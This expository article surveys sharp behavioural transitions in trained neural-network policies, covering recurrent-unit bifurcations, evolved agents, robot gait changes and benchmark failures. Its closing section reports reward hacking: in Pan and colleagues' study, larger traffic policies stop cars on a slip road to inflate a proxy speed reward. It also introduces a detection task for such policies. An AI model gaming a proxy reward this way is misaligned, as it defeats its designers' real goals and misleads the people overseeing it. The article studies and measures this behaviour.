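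To look for hysteresis in the robot, engineers would have to change the load during a run, perhaps by pouring sand into its box and then letting it out. Separate runs that each begin with a hidden state of zero would not reveal it, because the unit then goes up if $b$ is even slightly positive and down if it is slightly negative. The switch therefore appears at $b = 0$ in whatever order the engineers run the tests.

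Large networks can also behave this way. In *Multi-tasking via baseline control in recurrent neural networks*, Ogawa, Fumarola and Mazzucato (2023) gave each unit a constant input, then slowly increased and decreased the variation in these inputs across units. The average activity jumped at certain levels of variation. In some ranges, two kinds of activity were possible, such as a steady state and chaos, and the network stayed in whichever it was already in. However, the network had random, untrained weights and was not used to control anything.

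Hysteresis in a robot's behaviour can also come from the machine or process its network controls, which may have several stable states of its own. Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, fit neural-network models to such systems. With one variable, their condition for a stable state is again a slope below 1.

A closed loop can bifurcate even when the policy has no memory. Suppose a robot corrects a lean $x$ by an amount proportional to it, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t - kx_t = (1-k)x_t$. At $k = 1.9$, each correction overshoots, but the lean shrinks by a tenth each step, to 12% of its original size after 20 steps. At $k = 2.1$, it grows by a tenth each step, to almost seven times its original size after 20 steps. The value of $k$ depends on the body as well as the policy, so a slightly more responsive body could raise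 $k$ above 2 without any change to the network.

Pak, Le Thien and Agostino (2025), in *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System*, studied a more realistic loop, in which a simulated child pumps a swing by changing the length of the pendulum. They varied $A$, which sets how strongly the controller responds to the body's movement. At low values, the swing comes to rest. At a critical value, it starts to swing steadily, a change from rest to a cycle called a Hopf bifurcation. At still higher values, the cycle's period doubles repeatedly until the motion becomes chaotic and the swing goes over the top.

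The controller in this model is a hand-written equation, not a trained network, but its simplicity makes the source of the bifurcation clear. Its internal state $u$ obeys

$$\dot u = \phi\,(A \tanh(\rho v) - u),$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the length changes and φ and ρ are positive constants. If the body is held still at any given $v$, $u$ settles at $A\tanh(\rho v)$, and it does so for every value of $A$. The controller alone has one attractor throughout, and the bifurcations exist only in the loop.

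### A path that crosses a boundary

In the one-unit network that starts each run at zero, crossing $b = 0$ changes which attractor the starting state leads to. Both attractors exist on either side of this switch, so it is not a bifurcation. The set of states that lead to an attractor is its basin of attraction. With $w = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, the boundary between the two basins is at zero, so a start at −0.01 ends at −0.86 and a start at 0.01 ends at 0.86. Similarly, a policy that responds smoothly to everything it observes can still show a sharp transition if a small change moves its path across a boundary between success and failure.

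Timing helps distinguish crossing a basin boundary from losing an attractor. Near the boundary, each update multiplies the distance from it by 1.5, so starting ten times closer adds about six updates to the delay. When an attractor has just vanished, being ten times closer to the threshold makes the delay about three times as long. Runs near a basin boundary also tend to have mixed outcomes, because small random disturbances decide which side each run ends up on. A slight push early in a run should reverse its outcome.

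Some failures of a simulated agent built by Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, fit this description. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) describes a round body that moves left and right beneath falling objects and must catch circles but avoid diamonds. Seven distance sensors feed five recurrently connected interneurons, which drive two motor neurons. Beer set the weights by artificial evolution, in which a program repeatedly makes random changes to candidate networks and keeps those that score well.

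The best agent averaged 97.08% over 10,000 random starting positions, but it failed in very narrow bands where objects started almost directly overhead. The body, the network and the surroundings are all mirror-symmetric, so when a diamond starts exactly overhead, nothing pushes the agent to either side. It stays put and catches the diamond instead of avoiding it.

A hypothetical example shows why the bands are so narrow. Suppose the agent's distance from the diamond's centreline grows by 20% at every step, the diamond lands after 20 steps, and the agent must be at least one unit away by then. The distance grows by a factor of about 38, so the agent gets hit only if it starts within 0.026 units of the centreline. The final distance is proportional to the starting distance, so only the score changes abruptly. Beer also found two broader dips in performance for circles, at positions between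 the 24 he had used during evolution. These look more like the result of gaps in the agent's training.

### Too little information

Sometimes a policy fails because information it needs has dropped out of its memory or was never within range of its sensors. Suppose a robot has no recurrent memory and its network receives only the last ten observations, covering a fifth of a second. A lamp flashes once to show whether to turn left or right at a fork. If the flash is the oldest of the ten observations when the robot turns, the robot can still choose correctly every time. If it turns one step later, the flash is no longer in its input and it can only guess, so its success rate falls from 100% to 50%. A language model that can take in only a limited amount of text may have a similar threshold.

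Losing information can also degrade performance gradually. Suppose the robot must tell two loads apart by averaging noisy readings of its knee angle, and the standard deviation of a single reading is twice the difference in angle between the loads. It will be right 60% of the time with one reading, 69% with four and 84% with sixteen, so shortening its memory would reduce its accuracy little by little. A sharp threshold suggests that a single necessary piece of information is lost all at once.

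Two signs suggest an information limit. First, performance falls to the level of the best possible guess and stays there, whereas a robot that falls over may do far worse than guessing. Second, retraining with the same observations and memory doesn't help, but supplying the missing information does, for instance by leaving the lamp on until the robot reaches the fork.

Engineers should check whether the robot can use its position to get around the network's memory limit. After a flash to the left, it could walk along the left side of the corridor and later turn towards the nearer wall. Its position would then record which side the flash was on, which its network cannot do. Beer points out more generally that an agent with a body can offload part of a problem onto its surroundings. A calculation of what a network can remember may therefore underestimate what the whole robot can do.

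### A physical limit

Suppose the load-carrying robot weighs 15 kg. When it lifts one leg in a crawl, two of the other three carry almost all the weight, half each. If each of those feet presses on the ground 0.2 m to one side of its knee, the knee motor must supply a torque of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(15 + m) \times 9.81 \times 0.2 = 0.981\,(15 + m) \text{ newton metres}$$

for a load of $m$ kilograms. That comes to 27.5 at 13 kg and 28.4 at 14 kg. If the motor can supply no more than 28, the threshold is about 13.5 kg.

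A shortfall of less than 2% in knee torque has a disproportionate effect on the robot's walking because the shortfall grows as the knee folds. Folding moves the knee further to the side of the foot, which raises the torque it needs and makes it fold faster.

If the motors are responsible, their torque should be at its limit just before a fall, and changing that limit should move the threshold by a predictable amount. Engineers can test this in a simulator by raising the limit by 10% without changing the network. The robot should then manage about 16.4 kg, unless something else fails first.

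However, a motor at its limit does not prove that the task is impossible. On straighter legs, with the foot only 0.18 m to the side of the knee, the robot would need just 25.6 newton metres at 14 kg, so a better policy could carry the load with the same motors. To show that no policy could, engineers would have to calculate the torque needed in the most favourable posture and gait. If they can't, it is still useful to know whether policies trained in quite different ways all fail at the same load.

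### Bifurcations while a network trains

Training can take a network through a bifurcation because it changes the weights. With many units, the slope in the one-unit example becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, which describes how a small change in each unit's activation affects every unit at the next update. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which disturbances in particular directions grow or shrink. A fixed point is stable when every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, and loses stability when the largest passes 1. If the largest eigenvalue is complex, disturbances rotate as they grow, and the network may begin to oscillate.

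DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, tracked the largest eigenvalue while training networks of 32 recurrent units on a task with a hidden clock. At each step, a network received one of two symbols, but not the time, and had to output one of two states. The correct output for symbol b was always state 2, while for symbol a it was state 1 during the first half of a ten-step "day" and state 2 during the second half.

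Every network quickly learned symbol b, but its accuracy on symbol a stayed near 50% for an average of at least half of training. Accuracy on a then rose rapidly from below 65% to above 90%. During the plateau, each symbol had one stable fixed point, and any oscillation around it died away. Later the largest eigenvalue passed 1 and the oscillations persisted, which gave the network a way to track time. On average over 15 trials, accuracy on symbol a crossed 75% when the eigenvalue was close to 1.

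The networks could have obtained the information they needed during the plateau by counting steps from the start, but their hidden states did not retain it. The plateau also looks like an information limit because the networks gave each state a probability of about one half on symbol a. An oscillation that shrinks to 0.9 of its size at every step has only 0.2% left after 60 steps, the length of the training sequences. At 0.99, 55% is left after 60 steps but only 16% after 180. This is consistent with DelMastro and colleagues' finding that with sequences of 180 steps the eigenvalue had to be larger before accuracy crossed 75%, though they attribute this to the need for a more precise period over longer times.

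This evidence is a correlation between two curves. A more direct test would be to hold the eigenvalue below 1 during training and see whether the plateau continues. In a second task, the networks had to register how long ago the last non-blank symbol had arrived. The timing was similar but the bifurcation was different, as the networks left the plateau when a second stable fixed point appeared for blank input.

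Bifurcations can disrupt training as well as help it. For example, a single unit without tanh, $z_{t+1} = az_t + c$, settles at $c/(1-a)$. This value is $10c$ when $a$ is 0.9 and $100c$ when $a$ is 0.99, and it grows without bound as $a$ approaches 1. Its sensitivity to $a$ is $c/(1-a)^2$, which rises from $100c$ to $10{,}000c$ as $a$ goes from 0.9 to 0.99. Training uses such sensitivities, called gradients, to decide how far to move each weight, so training can move the weights much too far near the bifurcation.

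In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) studied a class of recurrent networks of any size made from piecewise-linear units. They proved that the gradient becomes infinite at a bifurcation where a stable fixed point or cycle moves off to infinity. At another type of bifurcation, where a fixed point or cycle meets the border between two linear regions, the gradient falls to zero and learning stalls. They also trained a network to reproduce the recorded voltage of a rodent neuron. The network was already doing this quite well when its error suddenly jumped, and they traced the jump to a bifurcation after which the network's output diverged.

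Eisenmann and colleagues also tried a training method that keeps pulling the network's state towards values inferred from the data. It provably prevents the first type of bifurcation, and in their example the error then fell smoothly. This is better evidence that bifurcations cause the jumps than timing alone, although the method may also help in other ways. However, they cite earlier work by Ribeiro and colleagues that looked for a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance and did not find one.

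Learning can also be sudden without a bifurcation. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, trained networks to receive a stream of random numbers, store two marked ones and output their sum at the end. One network of 40 units made little progress for 120 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then improved abruptly. Within a few epochs, the layout of its slow points (states in which activity is almost still) had changed.

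To test whether such points were true fixed points, they studied networks whose recurrent activity could be described by a single number. These networks learned a line of almost motionless states covering every possible sum from 0 to 2, and this line could form without a bifurcation. Such a memory only has to drift slowly relative to the length of the task. If the stored value drifts by 0.001 a step, it is off by 0.04 after 40 steps, which hardly matters for a sum of up to 2. Counting only exact fixed points would therefore miss the change that made the task possible.

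Haputhanthri and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that encourages slow structures. The term shortened the plateau, which suggests that the structures help cause the improvement. However, a change in the slow points isn't always enough to improve performance. In another network, the slow points rearranged at about epoch 800 with only a brief spike in the error, and performance did not improve until they rearranged again at about epoch 2,500.

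In all of these cases, any bifurcation happened during training. Training can also build a bifurcation into the finished system. Dack, Plesa and Ouldridge (2026), in *Recurrent neural chemical reaction networks trained to switch dynamical behaviours*, trained chemical reaction networks, modelled on recurrent neural networks, to behave differently in different ranges of a parameter. They specified the behaviour for each range, and training produced the bifurcation between them. A robot rewarded during training for two distinct gaits could in principle acquire a bifurcation in the same way.

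### Evolved agents that switch without one

Beer's agent was evolved only on circles and diamonds, but he later tested it on shapes in between. A parameter α blends the outlines, from a circle at 0 to a diamond at 1. The agent showed categorical perception, sorting a continuous range of shapes into two discrete groups, one to catch and one to avoid. Varying α can therefore switch a single frozen network's strategy from catching to avoiding.

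The agent tells the shapes apart by centring itself under the object and then scanning back and forth. Under a circle, the scans get smaller until the agent is directly beneath it, while under a diamond, the agent eventually makes a large move away. The first half of the motion is similar for both shapes, and the paths diverge at the second change of direction. Because the agent works in a closed loop, Beer analyses the network, body and surroundings as one coupled system before turning to the neurons.

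Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, studied a similar agent with only two interneurons. It had to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines, and in other trials it had to balance a pole attached to its body. They evolved it on the pole alone for 500 generations and then on both tasks for another 1,500. The best agent scored 95.8% at sorting objects and 95.4% at balancing, although no input indicated which task it was facing and its weights never changed. Agents evolved for only one task were little or no better than random networks at the other.

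Candadai and Izquierdo found that their agent switches behaviour without any bifurcation in the network alone, at least at the sensory inputs they examined. They tested whether the network has a separate attractor for each behaviour, with the input selecting one through a bifurcation. To do this, they held the input at values that occur while the agent catches circles, avoids lines or balances the pole, and let the network settle from many starting states. It always had exactly one attractor, a fixed point. This point moved as the input changed, but no attractor appeared, vanished or changed type between the three behaviours.

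During part of each run, the activity of the two interneurons was almost identical in circle-catching and pole-balancing, and so were the motor outputs. But the agent was holding the circle at the edge of its field of view, while it was keeping the pole near the centre. Different activity earlier in the run had brought it into these different positions, and from there the same small movements back and forth worked for both tasks. A researcher who recorded activations only during that phase could not tell which task the agent was doing.

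During a run the network never reaches the fixed point, because the agent and the object keep moving and change its input before it gets there. Its behaviour depends on the path it takes towards a fixed point that keeps shifting. The bifurcation analysis in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents* (Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo, 2023) similarly indicates that pairs of evolved agents keep an interaction going through activity that never settles into equilibrium.

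The results for the two-task agent don't show whether its whole loop bifurcates. The swing's controller also has only one attractor when the body is held still, yet the swing as a whole goes through several bifurcations. Candadai and Izquierdo compared separate tasks instead of varying one quantity in small steps, so they did not measure a threshold for their agent. A falling circle and an attached pole also obey different equations, so an experimenter would need a way to turn one gradually into the other before looking for a bifurcation between them. Connecting circles and lines would be easier. An experimenter could flatten the circle step by step, much as Beer varied α, and check whether the attractors of the network alone and of the complete loop change at the shape where catching turns into avoiding.

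## Transitions in a single trained policy as its task changes

Four-legged robots provide some of the best-documented changes of strategy in trained policies. A network with fixed weights can switch gaits when the commanded speed or the ground changes. In a walk, the robot moves its legs one at a time. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together. In a pace, the two legs on the same side move together, and in a bound, the front pair alternates with the hind pair. In a pronk, all four feet leave the ground at once.

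### Who decides when the gait changes

In many learned controllers, the user chooses the gait. Bellegarda and colleagues trained a policy that can produce nine gaits, but the user selects one and the network only adjusts how far and how often each leg swings. *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (2025) also treats the gait as a command, given as timing offsets between the legs. *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) switched one policy's gait every five seconds, from walk to trot, pace, bound and pronk, and then back again. The robot recovered its target speed after the switches in both directions. This shows that the policy can change gait safely, but the experimenters chose when each change happened, so the test can't reveal a threshold.

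Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions*, left the decision to a network. It has a single hidden layer of 256 units and receives only the desired and actual speed of the robot's body. It outputs the stepping frequency, the share of each cycle that a leg spends in the air, and the timing of three legs relative to the fourth. A conventional controller then calculates the motor torques from a simplified physical model. The training reward favoured staying upright, matching the desired speed and keeping down the cost of transport,

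$$\text{CoT} = \frac{P}{mgv},$$

where $P$ is the power the motors use, $m$ the robot's mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $v$ the speed. A 15 kg robot that uses 150 watts at 1 m/s has a cost of transport of about 1.

As the desired speed rose towards 2.5 m/s, the robot walked up to 0.9 m/s, trotted from 0.9 to 1.8 m/s, and then changed to a "fly-trot", in which all four feet are briefly off the ground. Among gaits that Yang and colleagues had tuned by hand, walking used the least energy below 0.8 m/s, trotting from 0.8 to 2 m/s, and fly-trotting above that. The network, which was trained to save energy, therefore switched gaits within about 0.2 m/s of the speeds at which switching saves energy.

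The change to a fly-trot may seem sharp only because of how the gait is defined. A gait counts as a fly-trot once each leg spends more than half its cycle in the air, so going from 49% to 51% changes the label with little change in the movement. The change from walk to trot is a better candidate for a sharp change in movement, because in the hand-tuned versions each hind leg has to shift its timing by a quarter of a cycle.

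The speed ramp also makes the thresholds less precise. In training, the desired speed rose by 1 m/s every second, which at two strides per second is an increase of 0.5 m/s during each stride. Holding the speed at 0.80 m/s, then 0.85 m/s, and so on would locate the change more precisely. Since this network has only two inputs, its designers could also tabulate its outputs for every combination of desired and actual speed.

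Yang and colleagues only ramped the speed upwards, so they could not detect hysteresis. *Multimodal bipedal locomotion generation with passive dynamics via deep reinforcement learning* tested a simulated two-legged robot with both rising and falling commands. The robot went from walking to running in less than two steps as the command rose, but took about four steps to return to walking as it fell. This doesn't establish hysteresis, because it shows a difference in how long the transitions take rather than in the command values at which they begin. A better test would hold each command value for many strides, approaching it once from below and once from above.

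### Energy, regular strides or avoiding falls

Biologists disagree about why animals change gait when they do. Hoyt and Taylor proposed that horses do it to save energy. Farley and Taylor proposed that horses start to gallop when the peak forces on their bodies reach a critical level, even though galloping uses more energy than trotting at that speed. Granatosky and colleagues found that, across nine species, irregular strides predict gait changes better than energy use does. *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions* (Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2024), the journal version of *DeepTransition*, used a robot to compare these explanations with a broader one, that animals change gait to remain viable, meaning able to avoid a fall.

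One network was trained to walk on flat ground and another to trot, each with its gait imposed, and the two were compared across a range of speeds. Above a certain speed, the trot used less energy. It also had more regular strides, rotated the body less and withstood harder sideways pushes. No network changed gait in this experiment. The comparison predicts where a change would help, but it can't establish which benefit matters because several appear together.

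A gait may take more energy at some speeds partly because the animal or robot never uses it there, which complicates the energy explanation. The high energy use would then be a result of the usual switching speed as well as a possible reason for it. Horses use much more energy when they have to trot at speeds at which they would normally walk or gallop. The simulated robot's energy use also rose steeply when Shafiee and colleagues lengthened or shortened its stride to reach speeds it had not trained for.

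Bellegarda and colleagues tested speeds in the finest steps of these gait studies, every 0.1 m/s from 0.3 to 3 m/s. At each speed they tried 100 combinations of body height, foot clearance and foot position for every gait. Walking used the least energy up to 0.9 m/s, and pacing used the least above that. But when the feet had to swing directly beneath the hips, trotting used the least energy at low speeds, so the most efficient gait depends on posture as well as speed. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared speed error and energy use for four gaits and also found that none was best at every speed.

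Saving energy does not lead to the same gait in every study. Bellegarda and colleagues cite work by Fu and colleagues, who trained separate networks to save energy at three speeds and got a pronk at 1.5 m/s. At that speed, Yang and colleagues' robot trotted, and the gait that used the least energy in Bellegarda and colleagues' sweep was a pace. Energy saving is therefore a poor predictor of which gait a new robot will use unless one also knows the robot's body and controller.

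Shafiee and colleagues observed a single network changing gait on ground with gaps. Their simulated robot trotted up to a row of eight gaps, each 14 to 20 cm wide and separated by 14 cm platforms, and switched to a pronk to cross them. A real robot did the same over four gaps and went back to trotting after the last one. In the simulation, the cost of transport rose from 0.84 to 0.93 after the change and the peak forces on the feet also increased, which is evidence against explaining the change by savings in energy or reductions in force. Stride duration became more regular, with its coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) falling from 0.38 to 0.31.

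Changing the reward gave stronger evidence. Shafiee and colleagues trained 64 networks, varying the reward weights on viability, energy and peak force between zero, low, medium and high. The best network, with a high weight on viability and low weights on the other two, crossed 99.25% of 2,400 gaps. A network with a medium weight on viability and no penalty for energy or force crossed 98.67%, so neither penalty is needed to produce the gait change. In two other successful networks, the cost of transport fell after the change even though the reward did not include energy, so a gait can evidently save energy without being selected for that reason during training.

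It is harder to say whether the robot changes gait to avoid falling. All 16 networks with no weight on viability stood still. A robot that stands still is in little danger of falling, so the viability term probably rewards progress as well as safety, and removing it tests both at once. Shafiee and colleagues forced other networks to use one gait throughout, and these succeeded 48% of the time with a walk, 13% with a trot and 25% with a bound. They did not force a pronk, so we don't know whether the robot benefits from changing gait or would do just as well pronking all the way.

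Their conclusion that only viability improved on both kinds of ground depends on how they define it. On flat ground they include regular strides in viability, but over gaps they mainly mean avoiding falls. If regularity is counted separately, it also improved on both. Regularity was not one of the three reward terms they varied, so it may be a by-product, or it may help the robot avoid falls by making its landings more predictable. Avoiding falls is the most plausible explanation for the pronk over gaps, but the case for it on flat ground is much weaker.

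### How the switch could arise

Even if the robot pronks to avoid falling, that doesn't explain what makes it stop trotting at a particular distance from the first gap. The network receives sensor readings and the state of four oscillators, one for each leg. It adjusts the oscillators, which set the positions of the feet.

Shafiee and colleagues tested which sensor readings matter. Success fell by 50% without the distance from the front feet to the gap, and to 16% without the sensor that registers tilt and acceleration. However, they trained a new network for each set of sensors, so the results concern what a network needs in order to learn the task. To find out what triggers the change in the original network, they would have to alter a reading while that network is running.

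At least three mechanisms would fit the recorded behaviour. The network's outputs could change abruptly when the front feet come within a certain distance of the gap. The outputs could instead change smoothly while the legs gradually synchronise. To turn a trot into a pronk, one diagonal pair of legs must gain half a cycle on the other, which takes a quarter of a second if its frequency is 2 Hz higher. Or the first jump could alter the joint and foot readings in a way that triggers another jump, so that the closed loop sustains the pronk.

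A smooth change in the network's outputs can also cause an abrupt change in the oscillators. In the controller of Bellegarda and colleagues, the network sets the frequency of each leg's oscillator, while a coupling between the oscillators pulls the legs towards the timing of the gait that the user has selected. The pull on a leg is proportional to the sine of its timing error relative to each other leg, with a strength of 10. Take just two legs whose oscillators have an amplitude of 1, and let δ be the angle by which their relative timing departs from the prescribed one. The pull acts on both legs, so its effect on δ is doubled:

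$$\dot\delta = \Delta\omega - 20\sin\delta,$$

where Δω is the difference between the two frequencies. Since the sine cannot exceed 1, δ can settle only if Δω is at most 20 radians per second, or about 3.2 Hz. With a difference of 2 Hz, the legs settle about 39 degrees away from the prescribed timing. At 3.3 Hz they never settle, and one leg repeatedly overtakes the other. The gait breaks down through a bifurcation in the oscillators, although the network's output has changed only slightly.

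The gap-crossing network had no such coupling except in the forced-gait tests, so its change of gait must have a different cause. Researchers could take a recorded moment of trotting, keep every other input fixed and gradually reduce the distance to the gap. If the outputs jump, it would make sense to search the hidden layers for the source. If they change smoothly, it would make more sense to examine the oscillators, the body and the feedback between them. The network is feedforward, so it carries no activations from one moment to the next, and any hysteresis would have to come from outside it.

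### A hatch moved by four centimetres

In *WasserMan*, a benchmark for underwater robots, Belov, Erkhov and colleagues (2026) report that a policy's performance collapsed completely after a small change to the scene. A simulated underwater vehicle with an arm must grip a hatch, open it to between 80 and 105 degrees, and hold it steady for one second. Its policy receives images from a wrist camera and readings of the robot's own state. The policy learned from 76 demonstrations, all with the hatch in the same place.

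Belov and colleagues trained three networks and tested each from the same 30 starting states. All 90 attempts succeeded with the hatch in its usual place, but none succeeded when the researchers moved it 4 cm in either direction along one axis.

The task was still physically possible at both new hatch positions. Belov and colleagues ran a reference controller, a hand-written program with direct access to the hatch's position, in the same body and from the same 30 starting states. It opened the hatch all 30 times at each position, so the policy's complete failure cannot be explained by the arm being unable to reach the hatch or the vehicle being unable to brace itself.

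However, the task may still be possible when the reference controller fails. In another test, Belov and colleagues delayed the motor commands. The policy still opened the hatch in all 90 attempts, while the reference controller opened it in only 16 of 30. If they had treated the reference controller as an upper limit, they would have concluded that the task was impossible from nearly half of those starting states.

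Comparing the policy with the reference controller also can't rule out the possibility that the policy lacks information, because the controller is given the hatch's position and the policy must work from images. Belov and colleagues ran two tests with the hatch in its usual place. When they froze the first image, every attempt failed. When they instead gave each robot live images from another robot's attempt, all 90 attempts succeeded. The policy evidently needs changing images, but they need not show its own view of the hatch. Perhaps it memorised where the hatch is and uses the camera mainly to track progress through the job. That would explain why moving the hatch lowers performance so much, but it is a guess from inputs and outputs, since Belov and colleagues did not trace the failure to any component of the network.

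The policy never opened the hatch to the required 80 degrees after it was moved in either direction, but it came much closer in one. Its widest opening was just under 79 degrees in that direction and under 34 degrees in the other. The direction of rotation also mattered, as success fell to 86.7% after a 5-degree turn one way and to 13.3% after the same turn the other way. The reference controller succeeded every time in both cases.

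Testing offsets of −4, 0 and +4 cm doesn't show how success changes between them. Success might fall steadily by 25 percentage points per centimetre, stay near 100% until 3.9 cm, or collapse within the first few millimetres. All three curves would meet the definition of a sharp transition on this grid, but the width of the drop could be anything up to 4 cm. Belov and colleagues later tried offsets of 0.5 and 1 cm, but on policies with altered training data or input history, so those tests don't add points to the original policy's curve. Testing every half centimetre from −4 to +4 cm would take 17 positions and 1,530 attempts, slightly fewer than the 1,620 in their main comparison of policies.

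Testing even one intermediate value can be informative. Belov and colleagues also removed the part of the low-level controller, which carries out the policy's commands, that corrects persistent errors. Success at opening the hatch again fell from 100% to zero. Here they also tested the correction at half strength and found intermediate success, so some of the decline happens on each side of that setting.

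The choice of tested values affects ordinary benchmark scores too. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changes the scene while a robot is working and tests two settings for each type of change. The largest gap in success rate between two settings of the same change was 12.2 to 36.4 percentage points, depending on the policy. *ROBOGATE* (2026) instead estimates the value at which a robot arm's success rate crosses 50%. For friction, the estimate was 0.492 (95% interval 0.450 to 0.545). For the object's mass, it was 0.422 kg, but the interval ran from 0.097 to 0.747 kg, which the paper attributes to interactions between mass and the other parameters. A gradual decline can also cross 50%, so these estimates alone don't show how sharp the drop is.

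### A catching robot with delayed vision

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, measured how a humanoid robot's success at catching thrown boxes declined as the images from its onboard camera were delayed. In simulation, they tested seven delays of up to 160 milliseconds and recorded the share of 640 throws that the robot caught at each delay. They tested two versions of the controller, one trained with varying delays in its information about the box and one trained without varying delays.

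| Added delay (ms) | Trained with varying delays | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4% | 80.8% |
| 20 | 87.2% | 79.1% |
| 40 | 83.0% | 71.7% |
| 60 | 72.7% | 65.8% |
| 80 | 60.9% | 50.8% |
| 120 | 32.3% | 27.0% |
| 160 | 19.7% | 11.1% |

Both versions get worse with each increase in delay, but neither collapses between neighbouring values. The largest drop is 28.6 points, over 40 ms. By linear interpolation, success falls from 80% to 20% over about 113 ms in the version trained with delays and 128 ms in the other, which is most of the tested range. But if Jia and colleagues had tested only 0 and 160 ms, both versions would have met the definition of a sharp transition, as the underwater policy does with offsets of 0 and 4 cm.

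The shape of these curves is more reliable than the gap between them. Each version comes from a single training run, and repeating a test changed the result by up to 6 points. Jia and colleagues trained six controllers with varying delays, which caught between 81.6% and 91.7% of throws under standard conditions. Random variation between training runs could therefore account for much of the 5-to-11-point advantage in the table.

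Jia and colleagues also tested the same controller with exact data about the box instead of camera images, to find where the decline comes from. An extra 80 ms of delay lowered success from 88.3% to 76.4% with exact data, and from 88.4% to 60.9% with images. More than half of the loss therefore arises in the part of the network that interprets the images, which had never received delayed images in training.

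The same comparison helps explain the misses on longer throws. At 5 metres the robot caught 43.0% of boxes using its camera and 79.7% using exact data, so its body and motor skills were not the main obstacle. Adding longer throws to the training of the visual part raised success at that distance to 75.8%. But with small boxes, the controller caught only 21.6% even with exact data.

Jia and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations, using the eight numbers that pass from the visual part to the controller, and recovered the box's position and velocity. When the information about the box was at least 80 ms old, the probes estimated its current position more accurately than the old measurement did, so the network partly corrects for delay. They did not use the probes to explain why success declines as the delay grows. That would require repeating the measurement at each delay and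 checking whether the estimates get worse as the success rate falls.

Performance also declines gradually in *HLO-AMP* (2026), in which a robot moves boxes. Success fell to 87–99% of its normal level when the box's dimensions changed by 15%, and to 65–75% when they changed by 30%. Pushing the box three times as hard as in training left success at 98% of normal.

Smooth averages like these can still hide sharp thresholds, as with the robot tested on both carpet and tiles. Jia and colleagues' throws differ in speed, spin and aim, and a fast throw probably tolerates less delay than a slow one. The researchers could test whether each throw has its own abrupt limit by repeating it identically at each delay, with the same random disturbances, and noting the delay at which the catch first fails.

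## Transitions caused by training conditions

When each point on a plot is a separately trained network, explaining a jump in performance requires looking at the training process as well as the finished networks. Often a higher-reward solution was available at every value of the varied parameter, and the explanation has to account for why training reached it only at some values.

### Larger networks and faulty rewards

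Engineers often train a policy on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what they want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine deliberately faulty proxies and scored the results on the true reward. They used four simulated environments (traffic control, epidemic response, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid). The largest networks had a hundred to ten thousand times as many weights as the smallest, depending on the environment. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks got larger, and with four of those five it fell suddenly.

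One of the four transitions occurs at a simulated motorway junction. The policy controls cars on a slip road, and simulated human drivers fill the motorway. The true reward favours short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Large networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

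An example with invented numbers shows how stopping can score higher on the proxy than merging. Suppose ten cars on the motorway drive at 30 m/s, and everyone drives at 25 m/s if an eleventh car merges. If that car stops instead, the average speed is 300/11, or about 27 m/s. On a 3 km journey, merging takes everyone 120 seconds. If the eleventh car stops, the other ten arrive in 100 seconds, but if it waits ten minutes and then drives the same 3 km in 100 seconds, the average journey takes about 155 seconds. The longer the car waits, the more it raises the average journey time, without limit, while it can lower the average speed only by its own share.

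This explains why the large networks' behaviour earns more reward, but not why the small networks behaved differently. All of them had the same reward, so the best action did not switch at the threshold. The proxy reward also rose rapidly there, which a switch in the best action would not cause, because the two actions would be worth the same at the point of the switch. The small networks could probably represent the stopping strategy, since Pan and colleagues' example of a well-behaved policy at this junction has a single hidden layer of four units, which should be enough to brake on a slip road. A more likely explanation is that training found the strategy only in larger networks. Pan and colleagues describe the behaviour on each side of the transition but did not examine activations, so the mechanism is unknown.

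The curves are also based on few networks. Pan and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used at each size, and they later collected only 10 to 23 clearly good or bad policies for each of five faulty rewards, across all sizes. With so few networks, a sudden fall could partly reflect chance differences in which policies learned the exploit.

In the insulin task, the true reward fell without a sudden transition. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward measured the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk by giving more insulin, which raised the cost. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200 or so units. Only the traffic policy changed abruptly, perhaps because a car either merges or doesn't, while a dose can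 increase gradually.

Pan and colleagues also varied three other things that make a policy more capable. In the traffic task, they rounded the chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic task, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly while the proxy hardly changed. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. They report these results as trends and identify the sudden falls only when comparing network sizes.

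Pan and colleagues found that policies exploited the proxy reward even when its correlation with the true reward was clearly positive. They calculated this correlation over 30 runs for each network they checked, and it was negative in only one case, the junction where speed replaced journey time. Checking that the two rewards usually rise and fall together is therefore a limited safeguard, because a correlation measured on ordinary behaviour gives little information about a strategy that the policy has not yet tried.

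### Detecting a harmful policy

In practice, the true reward may be hard to measure or unavailable. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives one trusted policy, usually a small network that people have judged acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward.

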